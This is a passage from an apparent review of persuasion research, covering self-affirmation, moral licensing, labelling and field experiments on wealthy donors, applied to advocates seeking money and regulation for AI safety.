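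That is a *d* of about 0.33, and both averages are still on the favourable side of the midpoint. The result is interesting because the students read no insult and learned nothing new about vegetarians. They imagined the criticism themselves, and it was harsher than vegetarians' actual judgment. In a follow-up with 67 people, meat-eaters guessed that vegetarians would rate their morality at −1.14 on a scale from −3 to +3, but vegetarians gave −0.33.

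A donor who received a letter attacking her motives would not have to guess what the sender thought of her. The letter might therefore provoke more dislike than these four questions did, or it might add little if she already assumed that the sender despised her.

### Shooting the messenger, and perhaps sparing the message

Minson and Monin also asked the students about eating meat, including whether killing animals for food is cruel. Vegetarians' views on meat are the equivalent of an advocate's claim that AI is dangerous. The group that had been harsher on vegetarians defended meat less, scoring 4.92 out of 7 compared with 5.15 for the other group, but this difference could be due to chance.

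Both groups had thought about being judged before they reached these items, so neither group's answers show what people believe when nobody reminds them of it. Minson and Monin later asked 37 new students for their views on meat without mentioning judgement, and their answers averaged 4.85. They suggested that students who felt judged became more attached to meat, unless they had first had a chance to disparage vegetarians and so no longer needed to resist their message.

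The researchers had not predicted this, and with 37 people in the comparison group, the gap between 5.15 and 4.85 could easily be chance. If this idea is right, a donor's irritation doesn't prove that she has rejected the argument. But if the gap is real, there was also a small backfire on belief, since students who felt judged and hadn't yet expressed any irritation ended up further from the vegetarians' position than students who weren't reminded of judgement.

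None of these studies measured what people ate afterwards. The rebel experiments also didn't measure whether participants ended up thinking the detective game was racist, so they can't show whether participants rejected the rebel's point as well as the rebel.

Direct accusations may have a different effect. According to *Overcoming the threat of anti-bias interventions* (2025), earlier research found that people often respond defensively to evidence that they or their group have treated others unfairly, by blaming the victims or finding justifications. In those studies, however, the accusation was itself the claim people were being asked to accept, so they could hardly reject one and accept the other. The philanthropist can deny that greed explains her conduct and still believe that AI systems could kill most people. That becomes harder if an advocate argues that only greed could stop someone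 from seeing the danger.

### Writing about one's values before bad news

Researchers have tested self-affirmation much more often as a way to prepare people for unwelcome facts than as a way to reduce their dislike of rebels. Geoffrey Cohen, Joshua Aronson and Claude Steele (2000) reported some of the best-known results in *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence*. Participants with strong views on capital punishment read evidence against their position. Those who had first affirmed another source of self-worth found it more persuasive than those who hadn't. In a further study on abortion, affirmed participants were more critical of someone who argued for their own side and became less sure of their own opinion.

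That last result suggests that self-affirmation does more than put people in an agreeable mood, because that mood would have made them kinder to an ally.

Health researchers then took up the method. In a typical study, as Epton describes it, one group completes a self-affirming task and another does something neutral. Both then read about a health risk, such as the effects of smoking or drinking, before answering questions about it. With four colleagues, Epton pooled 144 such tests in *The impact of self-affirmation on health-behavior change* (2015). The average effects were small but positive:

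- accepting the message: *d* = 0.17, from 34 tests
- intending to change: *d* = 0.14, from 64 tests
- changing behaviour: *d* = 0.32, from 46 tests

If the first figure applied to the philanthropists in the earlier example, an advocate could raise an average rating of 6 out of 10 to about 6.3 by turning an order into a suggestion.

The behaviour figure is odd because, if self-affirmation works by making people more willing to accept a message, its effect should be largest on acceptance and smaller on behaviour. The pattern could arise because different experiments measured different outcomes, or because journals prefer studies in which behaviour changed. A second meta-analysis, *Self-affirmation and responses to health messages* (2015), found that studies with larger effects on intentions did not have larger effects on behaviour. As with the petitions in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments,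 a change in what people say is a poor guide to whether they will act.

*Reconceptualizing Self-Affirmation With the Trigger and Channel Framework* (2019) proposes that affirmation changes behaviour when three conditions hold: people feel threatened, they have the means to change, and the affirmation comes at the right moment for both. A smoker who has just seen a frightening scan and has a clinic appointment would meet all three. A donor might too, if the case for AI safety made her doubt her past giving and she had a specific grant to consider.

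The first condition is a problem for advocates. According to the theory, reassurance should help most when readers feel that their own judgement or character is in question. The plain letter to the philanthropist doesn't criticise her, so reassurance may have little effect. A ranking message would create that feeling, but somebody who sends one is unlikely to begin by reassuring the reader.

Reassurance can also reduce persuasion. *Open-mindedness can decrease persuasion amongst adolescents* points out that researchers have usually paired self-affirmation with good arguments, which an open-minded reader ought to accept. Real health advice often sets an ideal that most people don't meet, and less defensive readers may be quicker to notice when that ideal is unreasonable. An advocate asking for an indefinite halt to research might find a reassured executive harder to persuade than a nervous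 one.

Recent experiments haven't clarified much. In *Do Negative Self-Evaluative Emotions Enhance Healthier Food Choices* (2024), self-affirmation had no significant effect on whether people chose healthy food. *Re-Examining the Link Between Grandiose Narcissism, Self-Esteem and the Processing of Negative Status-Related Information* (2026) deals more directly with status. Undergraduates who self-affirmed felt more competent and disparaged themselves less. In a word-recognition task that measured reaction times, the effect of affirmation seemed to depend on whether a student felt like a special person. But the questions measuring that feeling were too inconsistent with one another for us to learn much from the result.

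### The political tests

Studies of politics are a better comparison than studies of diet for a legislator, and perhaps for an executive with a public position on AI regulation. Cohen and colleagues (2007) proposed that when people have an identity on their minds, such as a political one, self-affirmation makes them more open to information that conflicts with it. Several later papers reported encouraging results, and reviews treated the idea as established.

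Eight research teams that had tried to build on it then shared their results. In *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior*, Lyons, Farhart and colleagues gathered 11 experiments, many of them unpublished, and included every one that researchers offered. One had 3,799 participants, though others were as small as the earlier studies they built on. The experiments measured belief in conspiracy theories, hostility to the other party, opinions of news sources and beliefs about disputed facts.

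Lyons and colleagues found no overall effect of self-affirmation. The theory predicts a benefit mainly for people who feel threatened, such as strong partisans reading facts that embarrass their party, so the researchers looked for an extra effect in those groups. With outcomes converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the pooled estimate was 0.00, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.011 to 0.006. On a scale from 0 to 10, that interval allows an average benefit of about a tenth of a point at most. Lyons and colleagues advise caution with the pooled figure because the outcomes were so varied, but none of the 11 experiments gave the results the theory predicts.

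They also point out that the study by Cohen and colleagues lacked a neutral group. It compared self-affirmed people with people who had written about failing to live up to an important value. The difference could have come entirely from the second group feeling worse, with affirmation having no effect.

Defenders of self-affirmation can object to these results on several grounds, many of which Lyons and colleagues state themselves. The 11 experiments applied the method to new questions rather than exactly repeating earlier studies. Researchers rarely measured whether the writing task had affirmed participants, partly because asking can itself change how they feel. The experiments also did not directly vary how threatened people felt. A Republican or Democrat filling in an online survey may feel only slightly threatened, whereas a senator who hears in a private meeting that she has sold out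 to technology companies would feel more so. But these objections also mean that there is no good evidence that reassurance would work on the senator.

### Bosses who feel incompetent

People with power have their own reasons to be defensive, because others expect them to know what they are doing. Nathanael Fast and Serena Chen (2009) studied this in four experiments and surveys, some with working adults and some in a laboratory. Among people who felt incompetent in their role, those with more power were more aggressive. When Fast and Chen boosted participants' sense of self-worth, the extra aggression disappeared.

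Fast, Ethan Burris and Caroline Bartel (2014) asked whether such people also stop listening. In a multinational oil and gas company, managers who doubted their own ability to manage asked employees for fewer suggestions, and their employees spoke up less. Quiet employees might have caused the managers' doubts, so a follow-up experiment made some participants feel less capable as managers. These participants sought less advice, thought worse of an employee who gave some, and adopted less of it.

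This is one of the few results in which disliking the messenger and ignoring the advice went together. It suggests that ranking someone low in insight could do more harm than ranking her low in generosity, at least if she already fears that she doesn't understand the subject well enough. That might describe a minister new to technology policy, but probably not an AI company founder who has spent fifteen years in the field and thinks he understands it better than his critics.

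The samples were small by today's standards. The self-doubt also concerned people's day-to-day management, and a letter from an outside group might not cause any self-doubt at all. Ministers and executives can't dismiss a Nobel laureate or a large investor as easily as a manager can dismiss an employee's suggestion, though they may resent the advice just as much.

How people react to a moral objection also depends on the objector's position. Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) note that research gives conflicting accounts of how colleagues treat people who object to wrongdoing. An objection can reaffirm shared values, or it can make the objector unpopular. In their experiments, people judged objectors less harshly when the objectors held formal authority, because they expected people in authority to speak up. If this holds for AI companies, a board member who questions a release should face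 less hostility than a junior engineer who raises the same concern.

### Reassurance in a real meeting, and the charge of flattery

An advocate can't realistically ask a billionaire to write about her values for eight minutes before a pitch, but could start the meeting by asking which of her past grants she is proudest of and why. An executive could describe a time when the company delayed something because it wasn't ready. A legislator might talk about a consumer law that took her six years to pass. As in the experiments, each of them would do the reflecting themselves, before hearing the difficult material.

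According to *The route to improve the effectiveness of negative PSAs*, a paper on public service advertisements, affirmation fails if the value people affirm matters less to them than the one under threat, or if the threatened area is unimportant to them. This makes the method hard to use in advertising, because advertisers don't know what each viewer cares about. Someone preparing for a single meeting has a better chance of finding out, but asking a donor about her sailing would achieve little if the threat is to her reputation for good judgement.

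Some people would call this reassurance flattery, since the advocate wants money or a vote. Rich and powerful people are used to visitors who praise their achievements and then ask for something. A donor who recognises the pattern may trust the advocate less than one who asks directly.

Psychologists do distinguish between the two. *Take a step back to see your own value* (2025) contrasts self-affirmation, which may help people face criticism openly, with self-enhancement, which some studies link to narcissistic traits and a distorted view of reality. On this account, asking a donor what she values is different from telling her that she is a visionary. Self-affirmation's mixed record with weak arguments supports the distinction too, because flattery that made people harder to persuade would be a strange kind of flattery. But in a meeting the line is thin. Fast and Chen found that boosting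 the self-worth of insecure people in power calmed them down, and they warned that flattering such a boss might also make him lose touch with reality. An AI executive who hears only how responsible the company is could come away calmer and no better informed. (There is also a worry that credit for past good deeds invites complacency, which researchers have tested separately.)

The vegetarian study suggests a kind of reassurance that is harder to mistake for flattery. Meat-eaters greatly overestimated how harshly vegetarians judged them. If donors and executives overestimate advocates' contempt in the same way, advocates can correct the mistake. A researcher who left an AI company might tell an executive that he worked there for six years, thought hard about staying and doesn't think the people who stayed are bad. Minson and Monin didn't test whether correcting the mistake reduces dislike,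 and it would work only for advocates who could say this truthfully, which rules out anyone who thinks the executive is acting out of greed.

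## Experiments on praise, labels and moral licensing

If criticism makes donors and leaders defensive, advocates could praise them instead. The risk is moral licensing, in which credit for one good deed leaves people freer to behave less well afterwards. (Self-affirmation mostly avoids this risk, because it reassures people without crediting them with a related good deed.)

Praise could also encourage more giving. A philanthropist who hears how much her first grant achieved might come to see herself as someone who funds AI safety, and give again for that reason. Psychologists call this moral consistency and have reported both it and moral licensing many times.

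### Two ways a good deed could excuse a bad one

On one account, good deeds earn *moral credits*, which work like a bank balance. A good deed raises someone's opinion of her own morality above the level she needs to feel comfortable, so she can then do something she considers wrong without dropping below it.

On the other account, good deeds give a person *moral credentials*, which change how a later act looks. An executive with a long record of careful releases might cut testing to two weeks and regard this as a sound technical judgement, because he believes a company like his would never be reckless.

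*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) describes what each account predicts. Moral credits should permit many kinds of lapse, except a blatant one in the same area as the good deed, which would make the person look like a hypocrite. Moral credentials should excuse only ambiguous acts in the same area. Credentials are therefore the greater concern for an advocate. A donor using credits might give less to a hospital, but an executive relying on credentials would be taking risks with AI.

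### Monin and Miller's hiring experiments

Research on licensing grew rapidly after Benoît Monin, who also ran the experiments on moral rebels, and Dale Miller published three studies in 2001. In the first, participants who had the chance to reject blatantly sexist statements were then more inclined than others to say that a certain job suited men better than women. In the second, participants who first had the chance to hire a woman or a Black applicant were more inclined to favour men or white people for another job. The original effect was large, with a *d* of 0.87.

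Later researchers found a much smaller effect. Many Labs 3, a project in which many laboratories ran the same experiments, repeated the first study with 3,134 participants. The effect was in the predicted direction, but *d* was only 0.15 (cited in Kuper and Bott, 2019, *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*).

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated the second study online with 932 Americans, after reviewers had approved the plan. On the question about race, *d* was between 0.02 and 0.08, depending on which participants they excluded. On the question about gender, participants with credentials were less inclined to favour men, by 0.38 to 0.50, which is the opposite of the predicted effect.

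The hiring question may also be a poor measure of bad behaviour. As Ferguson and colleagues point out, the scenarios described workplaces hostile to women or Black people, so a participant might choose a white man out of prejudice or to spare someone else a miserable job. Nobody praised the participants for their first decision, whereas an executive praised by an advocate also learns that somebody has noticed their behaviour.

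### What remains after correcting for missing studies

*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) pooled 91 studies and estimated an average effect of *d* = 0.31. Effects were larger in published studies than in unpublished ones, which suggests that some failures to find the effect went unpublished.

Small samples make this problem worse. In Ferguson and colleagues' later collection, half of the experiments on good deeds had 84 participants or fewer. With 42 people in each of two groups, a difference is statistically significant only if *d* is at least about

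1.96 / √(42 / 2) ≈ 0.43

If the true effect were 0.31, an experiment of that size would find a statistically significant result less than a third of the time, and only when it overestimated the effect. A journal that published only significant results would therefore report an average effect well above the true one.

Kuper and Bott tried to correct for publication bias. They started from a slightly larger meta-analysis and first fixed its mistakes, including an effect of about *d* = 0.5 that had been entered twice, as 3.2 and 3.5. After they merged overlapping results, 76 effects remained, with an average of 0.27. They then adjusted this average in two ways. The first method measures how much larger the effects are in small studies than in big ones and projects what a perfectly precise study would find. It reduced the average to −0.05. The second estimates how often non-significant results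 are missing, and it reduced the average to 0.18. Kuper and Bott suspected that the first method might correct too much and the second too little. Values from 0.06 to 0.16 are compatible with both.

Ferguson and colleagues had a different complaint, which was that earlier meta-analyses included only experiments whose authors expected to find licensing. They added experiments in which one good deed might lead to another, including many on the "foot in the door", a sales technique that starts with a small favour and then asks for a bigger one. Across 217 effects and 31,242 participants, the average was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. The average hides large differences, though, depending on what people had the chance to do next. In the table, positive numbers mean licensing and negative ones mean consistency. (Ferguson and colleagues use a measure called *g*, which is almost the same as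 *d*.)

| First act, then second | Source | Effects | Average | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All licensing studies | Kuper and Bott | 76 | 0.27 | −0.05 or 0.18 |
| Good deed, then a chance to do something bad | Ferguson and colleagues | 67 | 0.25 | −0.04 or 0.00 |
| Good deed, then a chance to do something good | Ferguson and colleagues | 109 | 0.03 | Not calculated |
| Small favour, then a request for a larger one | Ferguson and colleagues | 37 | −0.44 | −0.47 |

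A donor considering a second grant has a chance to do something good, and the experiments give little reason to expect her first grant to make her less generous. She might be more likely to agree if an advocate had first asked her for something small, such as half an hour's advice on hiring. An executive thinking about shortening safety tests is closer to the second row. The danger of licensing may be real in that case, but it is probably small and could be zero.

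Some of these experiments told participants that they were helpful or environmentally minded, which is the closest to praise. Ferguson and colleagues grouped them with other exercises that made people think about their character. The average effect for this group was −0.06, again indistinguishable from zero.

Neither the credits account nor the credentials account predicted these results well. In the researchers' main coding, licensing appeared where people should have feared looking like hypocrites and was absent where credentials should have been most useful. *Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, 2024) lists other proposed conditions and calls the matter "not well-understood". One proposal is that good deeds license bad behaviour if they were recent or required little sacrifice, but encourage consistency if they were further in the past or required more. The claim about recent deeds is in doubt.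 When Amanda Rotella and Pat Barclay repeated the study behind it, people who recalled something good they had done gave more to charity than people who recalled something neutral.

### Does it matter who is watching?

Rotella, Barclay and two colleagues later tested whether licensing depends on an audience by combining 115 experiments, with 21,770 participants, in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*. The average effect was 0.65 when participants answered directly to an experimenter or knew that someone would see their answers, and 0.13 when nobody was watching. Correcting for missing studies changed these figures to 0.51 and −0.01.

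The researchers' explanation is that keeping a good reputation takes less effort than earning one. Once other people think well of someone, she can behave slightly worse without losing their good opinion. If that is right, praising an executive in public is riskier than praising her in private, because public praise gives her a reputation she can rely on. Donors and leaders also have a much larger audience than most experimental participants.

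This finding would be important if it holds up, but the estimate for observed participants comes from only 11 effects and 546 people. After correction, it could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.79. The experiments also differed in many ways besides the presence of an audience. *Reply to PCIRR decision letter #185*, which Xiao and colleagues wrote before running their replication, cites a cleaner comparison. Many Labs 3 ran the same task online and with university participants, and the effects were nearly identical (0.17 and 0.15). The replication also found no sign that credentials mattered more to people who worry about their reputation.

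### Calling givers generous and refusers uncharitable

Kraut (1973), in *Effects of Social Labeling on Giving to Charity*, came much closer to ranking donors to their faces. He mailed residents of New Haven, Connecticut, three charity appeals, which hardly anyone answered. A woman then came to the door collecting for the Heart Association. She told a random selection of those who gave that they were generous and that she wished more people were like them. She gave some of those who refused a health leaflet, saying she was giving it even to "people like you who are uncharitable". An attached card added that such people make excuses. The remaining givers and refusers got the leaflet without comment.

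One to two weeks later, a man who didn't know what she had said came to collect donations for multiple sclerosis. He reached 153 people.

| Response to the first collector | Her comment | People reached again | Share lost | Average second gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave | "Generous" | 37 | 38% | $0.70 |
| Gave | None | 62 | 17% | $0.41 |
| Refused | "Uncharitable" | 27 | 18% | $0.23 |
| Refused | None | 27 | 18% | $0.33 |

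The praised givers gave more the second time, which is the opposite of licensing. The insulted refusers gave 10 cents less, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Gifts varied so much that the insult's true effect could have been anywhere from eliminating the average gift to raising it by about 20 cents. Kraut mainly tested whether labels both increased giving among givers and reduced it among refusers. The result was significant on the one-sided test he used because he had predicted the direction, but it would have narrowly missed significance on the usual two-sided test.

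The result is also uncertain because the second collector missed 38% of the praised givers. Kraut assumed that people were out for reasons unrelated to the experiment, but some may have been avoiding another collector. If we make the pessimistic assumption that everyone the second collector missed would have given nothing, the average falls to about $0.43 for the praised givers and $0.34 for the others, cutting the benefit of praise from 29 cents to 9.

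In a telephone survey afterwards, the insulted refusers remembered the first collector as less pleasant than other refusers did. Their dislike didn't carry over to the second collector, and how pleasant people found him was unrelated to how much they gave. Only 88 people answered the survey, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that when one AI safety group insults a donor, other groups may not suffer for it. Kraut never sent the first collector back to the same houses, so his study can't show what happens when the person who delivered the insult asks again.

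Steele's telephone experiment, in which insults made housewives more willing to help, seems to contradict Kraut's result for refusers. One possible reason is that Kraut's refusers had just turned down a charity, so "uncharitable" described something they had done. The housewives heard an unsupported claim about their reputation and may have been more eager to disprove it. A donor who has repeatedly declined to fund AI safety is more like the refusers. But Kraut's difference was small and uncertain while Steele's was large, so the two studies may not conflict.

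Kraut argued that people don't usually draw conclusions about their character from what they do, but that a label prompts them to. The correlation between the first gift and the second was 0.64 among people who heard a label, while there was almost no relationship among those who didn't. Burger and Caldwell (2003) found something compatible in *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*. People who received a dollar for signing a petition about homelessness thought of themselves as less altruistic than people who signed for nothing, and two days later they were less willing to work on a food drive. By the same logic, a donor who gives in return for a seat at an exclusive dinner might conclude that she gave for the dinner rather than out of altruism.

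One study of 153 people is too little evidence to rely on heavily. Ferguson and colleagues knew of no large replication even of the better-known experiments in which doing a small favour leads people to do a bigger one.

Richard Miller, Philip Brickman and Diana Bolen (1975) compared labels with instructions. At a school in Chicago, adults repeatedly told one class of fifth-graders that they were tidy and another that they ought to be. A third class heard neither message. The class told it was tidy dropped less litter, and the improvement lasted, while the lectured class did less well. The result fits the experiments on commanding language, but each message went to a single class, so differences between the classes or their teachers could explain part of it. Billionaires are also more likely than fifth-graders to question why someone is complimenting them.

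### Doing good to make up for doing wrong

Critics' accusations might work by making people feel guilty, since people sometimes do good to make up for something bad they have done, which is called *moral compensation*. In a 1969 experiment by Merrill Carlsmith and Alan Gross, participants who believed they had given someone painful electric shocks were more willing than others to volunteer for an environmental campaign.

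Ferguson and colleagues pooled 132 effects of this kind, from 14,443 participants, and found an average of 0.23 in favour of compensation. When they corrected for missing studies in two ways, the average fell to −0.08 and 0.10, neither distinguishable from zero. Before correction, failing to do good produced about as much compensation (0.27) as doing harm (0.25). This matters for donors because advocates usually accuse them of failing to give.

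In a well-known study, people who wrote about themselves using words such as "greedy" and "selfish" said they would give more to charity than people who used neutral words. A much larger replication found no difference.

Most participants in these experiments had done something wrong, or remembered or imagined doing so. But a philanthropist who reads that greed explains her conduct can deny it, and then she has nothing to make up for. Ho and colleagues (2015) came closest to testing a ranking message when they told participants that they harmed the environment more than other people did. According to Ferguson and colleagues, this did not affect how green the participants' later behaviour was.

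That null result should disappoint anyone who hopes to shame donors into giving, but it is not a backfire. Ferguson and colleagues also found no reliable evidence, under any of the conditions they examined, that confronting people with their wrongdoing makes them behave worse. The experiments on moral rebels and vegetarians showed that people dislike those who seem to judge them. The experiments in this section measured what people did next, and on average people behaved about the same as before or slightly better.

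### Praising an AI company for voluntary safety work

Suppose an AI company lets outside researchers test a model for six weeks before release, although no law requires it. Praise for this might lead the company's leaders to relax, which is the danger studied in research on moral licensing. The praise might also convince legislators, activists and voters that the industry needs less regulation.

Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz (2019) tested the second possibility in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* They ran survey experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials, who can all push for stricter environmental rules. In all three groups, participants who learned that companies had adopted voluntary environmental programmes, even fairly modest ones, were less inclined to seek tougher government regulation. The effect was strongest when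 every company in an industry took part.

This finding is more worrying for advocates of AI regulation than anything in the licensing literature, because the participants included the kinds of people who write laws and campaign for them. The effect could come from ordinary reasoning rather than a psychological quirk. If companies have already cut some of their pollution, a strict law has less left to achieve, and an official could reasonably prefer to work on something else. It would be a mistake, though, to treat a modest step as if it had solved most of the problem. The experiments measured what people said they wanted, and officials may vote differently under pressure from constituents.

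Two further findings suggest limits to the goodwill a company can earn. In research by Effron and Monin (2010), observers who knew of someone's good deeds were more forgiving of an ambiguous offence, but they condemned a blatant one in the same area as hypocrisy. *Pro-Environmental Behavior Triggers Moral Inference, Not Licensing by Observers* (2023) reports two experiments, with 198 and 501 participants, in which people did not judge misdeeds less harshly when the culprit had a record of green behaviour. A company known for careful testing might therefore get the benefit of the doubt over a six-week test that some experts consider too short, but it could expect little leniency for hiding a dangerous result.

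For an advocate, the audience for praise matters more than whether to give it. On this evidence, there is little risk in telling the chief executive privately that the outside testers found a serious flaw and that the delay was worth it, and it might encourage her to do the same again. Writing in a newspaper that the company proves the industry can regulate itself is riskier, particularly just after all its competitors have signed the same modest pledge. An advocate who wants both the tests and a law could publicly credit the company for the six-week delay and point out in the same paragraph that it is free to skip it next time.

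## Field experiments on asking wealthy people to give

The donors praised in Kraut's experiment gave the second door-to-door collector an average of 70 cents. A philanthropist deciding on $2 million may behave differently. Researchers studying richer donors have mostly worked with universities, which regularly ask their graduates for money and record who responds. Most of these experiments compare ways of making rich people feel that a gift is their own decision, which is nearly the opposite of the commanding letter, and none of them insulted donors.

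### One extra question on a reply card

For *Getting the Rich and Powerful to Give*, Kessler, Milkman and Zhang (2019) worked with the University of Pennsylvania. At the end of 2013, the university sent the same letter to 32,174 graduates who had given before. The reply card listed four things that gifts would support (student financial aid, student and academic life, residential life and special campus initiatives), each with a ticked box. On half of the cards, the university also asked graduates to mark which mattered most to them. It treated every gift as unrestricted regardless, so marking a choice gave donors a feeling of control without letting them decide how their gifts were used.

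Kessler and colleagues counted graduates as rich if the median household income in their neighbourhood was above $190,375, the cutoff for the top 5%. They counted graduates as powerful if they sat on a company's board of directors.

| Group | People mailed | Share who gave (standard card / extra question) | Average gift among givers | Average per person mailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 1,609 | 2.9% / 3.8% | $192 / $463 | $5.46 / $17.53 |
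| Company directors | 1,177 | 2.4% / 1.9% | $158 / $714 | $3.72 / $13.49 |
| Everyone | 32,174 | 2.5% / 2.4% | $235 / $286 | $5.87 / $6.82 |

The question led rich givers to give more than twice as much and directors to give four and a half times as much. It had no reliable effect on graduates who were neither rich nor powerful. It also did not change how many people gave, perhaps because few people study a reply card before they have decided to give.

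These are very large effects for one question, but they come from very few people. The percentages imply that only about 53 rich graduates gave anything. Among the directors, 11 people who saw the question gave about $7,850 in total, and 14 who didn't see it gave about $2,200. Because the gifts varied so much, the true difference per director could plausibly be anywhere from about $110 to $1,000.

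The comparison groups may also have given unusually little by chance. Rich graduates with the standard card gave less than other graduates did ($192 against $238), although their past gifts had averaged well over twice as much. To check whether a few large gifts explained the result, Kessler and colleagues capped gifts at $2,000, then $1,000, then $550. Most of the findings held, but at the lowest cap the rise in total giving by directors was no longer statistically significant.

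*High-Capacity Donors' Preferences for Charitable Giving*, by Alston, Eckel and colleagues, found no similar effect in a second experiment, run with a fundraising organisation at Texas A&M University. High-income donors did not respond to letters or emails, and the option to direct their gifts changed neither how many gave nor how much. The Pennsylvania result could still be real, since the two universities and their donors differ. But an advocate shouldn't expect to triple a donor's gift by asking which project she prefers.

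The better reason to ask is that asking takes almost no effort and avoids the reactance that an order provokes. The research group in the earlier example could ask the philanthropist whether she would rather pay for tests for biological risks or for attempts to evade human control. It would have to act on her answer, because someone who gives $2 million will ask for a report. The university ignored the boxes its graduates ticked, but a graduate who gives $463 will probably never find out.

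In the Pennsylvania experiment, the question worked best on graduates who had given recently and generously. Similarly, in the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the gain in signatures came mainly from people who already agreed with the petition. So far, experiments on wealthy donors provide more evidence about getting larger gifts from supporters than about winning over people who have never given.

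Levin, Levitt and List, in *A Glimpse into the World of High Capacity Givers*, studied more than 5,000 wealthy donors. Signals of a programme's high quality influenced their giving, while the price of giving mattered less. Like the Pennsylvania graduates, these donors changed how much they gave but not whether they gave. They also often took longer to respond than typical small donors, so an advocate who judges a letter by the first month's replies could overrate or underrate it.

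### "One person" or "one community"

Ashley Whillans, Eugene Caruso and Elizabeth Dunn (2017) changed only the wording of an appeal and gave donors no choice to make. They expected richer people, who tend to see themselves as self-reliant, to prefer appeals to *agency* (what one person can achieve) and poorer people to prefer appeals to community.

Scientific American's *Wealthy People Give to Charity for Different Reasons* describes two of the researchers' three studies. In the first, 185 visitors to the website of The Life You Can Save, an anti-poverty organisation, read one of two descriptions of its work. One said that it spreads "knowledge of what each person can do individually to reduce poverty". The other referred instead to "what all of us can do together". People with household incomes of $90,000 or more were more likely to click a "Donate Today" link after reading the first description,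 while people earning $40,000 or less were more likely to click after reading the second. The researchers couldn't see whether anyone who clicked then donated.

The second study fixed that problem. At a science museum, 474 visitors read one of the two appeals, entered a draw for $100 and made a binding decision about how much of the prize they would give away if they won. Richer visitors promised more after reading the appeal to agency than after reading the other appeal.

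UBC Psychology's *Q&A with PhD candidate Ashley Whillans* gives the wording of another pair of advertisements: "You=Life Saver. Like the sound of that." and "Let's Save a Life Together. Here's How." Again, richer people responded better to the version about themselves. According to Pacific Standard's *How to Convince the Rich to Donate Money*, Whillans and her co-authors concluded that the rich do not lack compassion and that a change of framing can readily overcome their reluctance. "Readily" seems too strong when the evidence is clicks and imaginary winnings, and $90,000 is far from great wealth.

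A larger test came in December 2015, when an elite American business school sent two emails and a letter to 12,316 of its graduates. Whillans and Dunn (2018), in *Agentic appeals increase charitable giving in an affluent sample of donors*, randomly assigned the graduates to one of two versions:

- Agency: "Sometimes, one person needs to come forward and take individual action." It ended: "Come forward and take individual action. Donate today."
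- Community: "Sometimes, one community needs to come forward and support a common goal." It ended: "Join your community and support a common goal. Donate today."

Graduates who got the agency version gave an average of $18.47, compared with $10.13 for those who got the community version. As in Pennsylvania, the version made no reliable difference to how many people gave. Among those who gave, the average gift was $432 with the agency version and $270 with the community version.

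This time, Whillans and Dunn found no sign that the agency version worked better in richer postcodes, or on chief executives and board members. This may be because nearly all of these graduates were well off, so there were few poorer people to compare them with. Postcodes are also a crude guide to what someone earns. The agency version did work better on people who had already given the school at least $6,653 in total.

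The first of two problems that make the result less certain is that the figures are slightly inconsistent. Whillans and Dunn report 500 donors and an average of $21.54 per graduate overall, but that average is higher than the average in either group. The comparison between the two versions covers 494 donors and seems to leave out six people who gave more than $14,000 each on average, which would be about a third of all the money. If more than about four-fifths of that money came from people who read the community version, that version raised more. However, Whillans and Dunn report that the difference remained when they capped the largest gifts.

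The second problem is that nobody received a neutral appeal, so it is unclear whether the agency version increased giving or the community version discouraged it.

The agency version does not seem to have worked by flattering people. Before the campaign, 52 of the school's MBAs rated both versions. They thought the agency version put more stress on individual action, but they did not think giving in response to it would do more for their social status or make them feel more powerful or important. Donors may like to feel that a grant is their own act without needing to be told that it puts them above others.

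Appeals to the giver's own satisfaction may work on people who aren't rich, too. *Do appeals to donor benefits raise more money* describes an experiment with 540,000 Alaskans. People who received an appeal stressing the benefits to the giver gave 20% more than the control group, while an appeal stressing the benefits to recipients had no effect on the average gift. The plain letter about AI risk describes only the benefit to everyone else.

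### Naming the people who give least

The experiments on wealthy donors didn't test ranking. Anya Samek and Roman Sheremeta tested it by publishing who had given the most or the least, but their participants were less wealthy.

Samek and Sheremeta (2014), in *Recognizing Contributors*, put 160 Purdue University students into groups of five for 20 rounds of a game. In each round, every student got 80 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot gave 0.4 tokens to each of the five members, so contributing one returned 2 tokens to the group but left the contributor 0.6 tokens worse off. After each round, everyone saw the five contributions, ordered from largest to smallest. Depending on the group, the screen also showed the names and photographs of all five students, only the top two contributors, only the bottom two, or nobody.

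Students contributed 29% of their tokens when the screen showed nobody's name and 55% when it showed everyone's. Naming only the bottom two contributors raised contributions about as much as naming everyone, but naming only the top two made no reliable difference.

Samek and Sheremeta (2015), in *Selective Recognition*, then ran a version with a real charity. They recruited 205 people from a Chicago suburb, gave each $10 and let them donate any part of it to the American Red Cross. Participants sat in circles of five to eight. Before deciding, they learned whose full names would be posted on a board beside their donations.

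| Who was named | Students: share of tokens given in the last five rounds | Suburban residents: average gift out of $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 15% | $5.26 |
| The two highest | 17% | $6.93 |
| The two lowest | 29% | $6.29 |
| Everyone | 34% | $6.02 |

Naming the lowest givers (shame) raised contributions in both experiments. Naming the highest givers (honour) raised them only in the second, where it produced the highest average contribution, although the differences among the three ways of naming people could be due to chance. Shame and honour seemed to work on different people. Shame cut the share of residents who gave less than $5 from 40% to 19%, while honour raised the share who gave all $10 from 25% to 49%. Honour's effect is more useful to an organisation that depends on a few very large gifts.

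Honouring the top contributors may have failed with the students because they played repeatedly. After a round in which a student gave more than the group's median, the student's next contribution tended to fall by about 18 tokens if the screen named the top two contributors, but by only 10 if it named the bottom two. Samek and Sheremeta suspect that the top contributors did not want to look like suckers. A donor who funds AI safety every year while her richer friends give nothing might worry that an award would make her look like one too.

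These results are the best experimental evidence that lowering people's standing can make them give more. However, the experimenters announced their rule in advance, so each person could avoid the bottom of the list by giving more, and they didn't call anyone stingy. In the earlier example, the philanthropist has already come last when she opens the ranking letter. That letter is closer to what Kraut's collector did when she called people uncharitable after they had refused to give.

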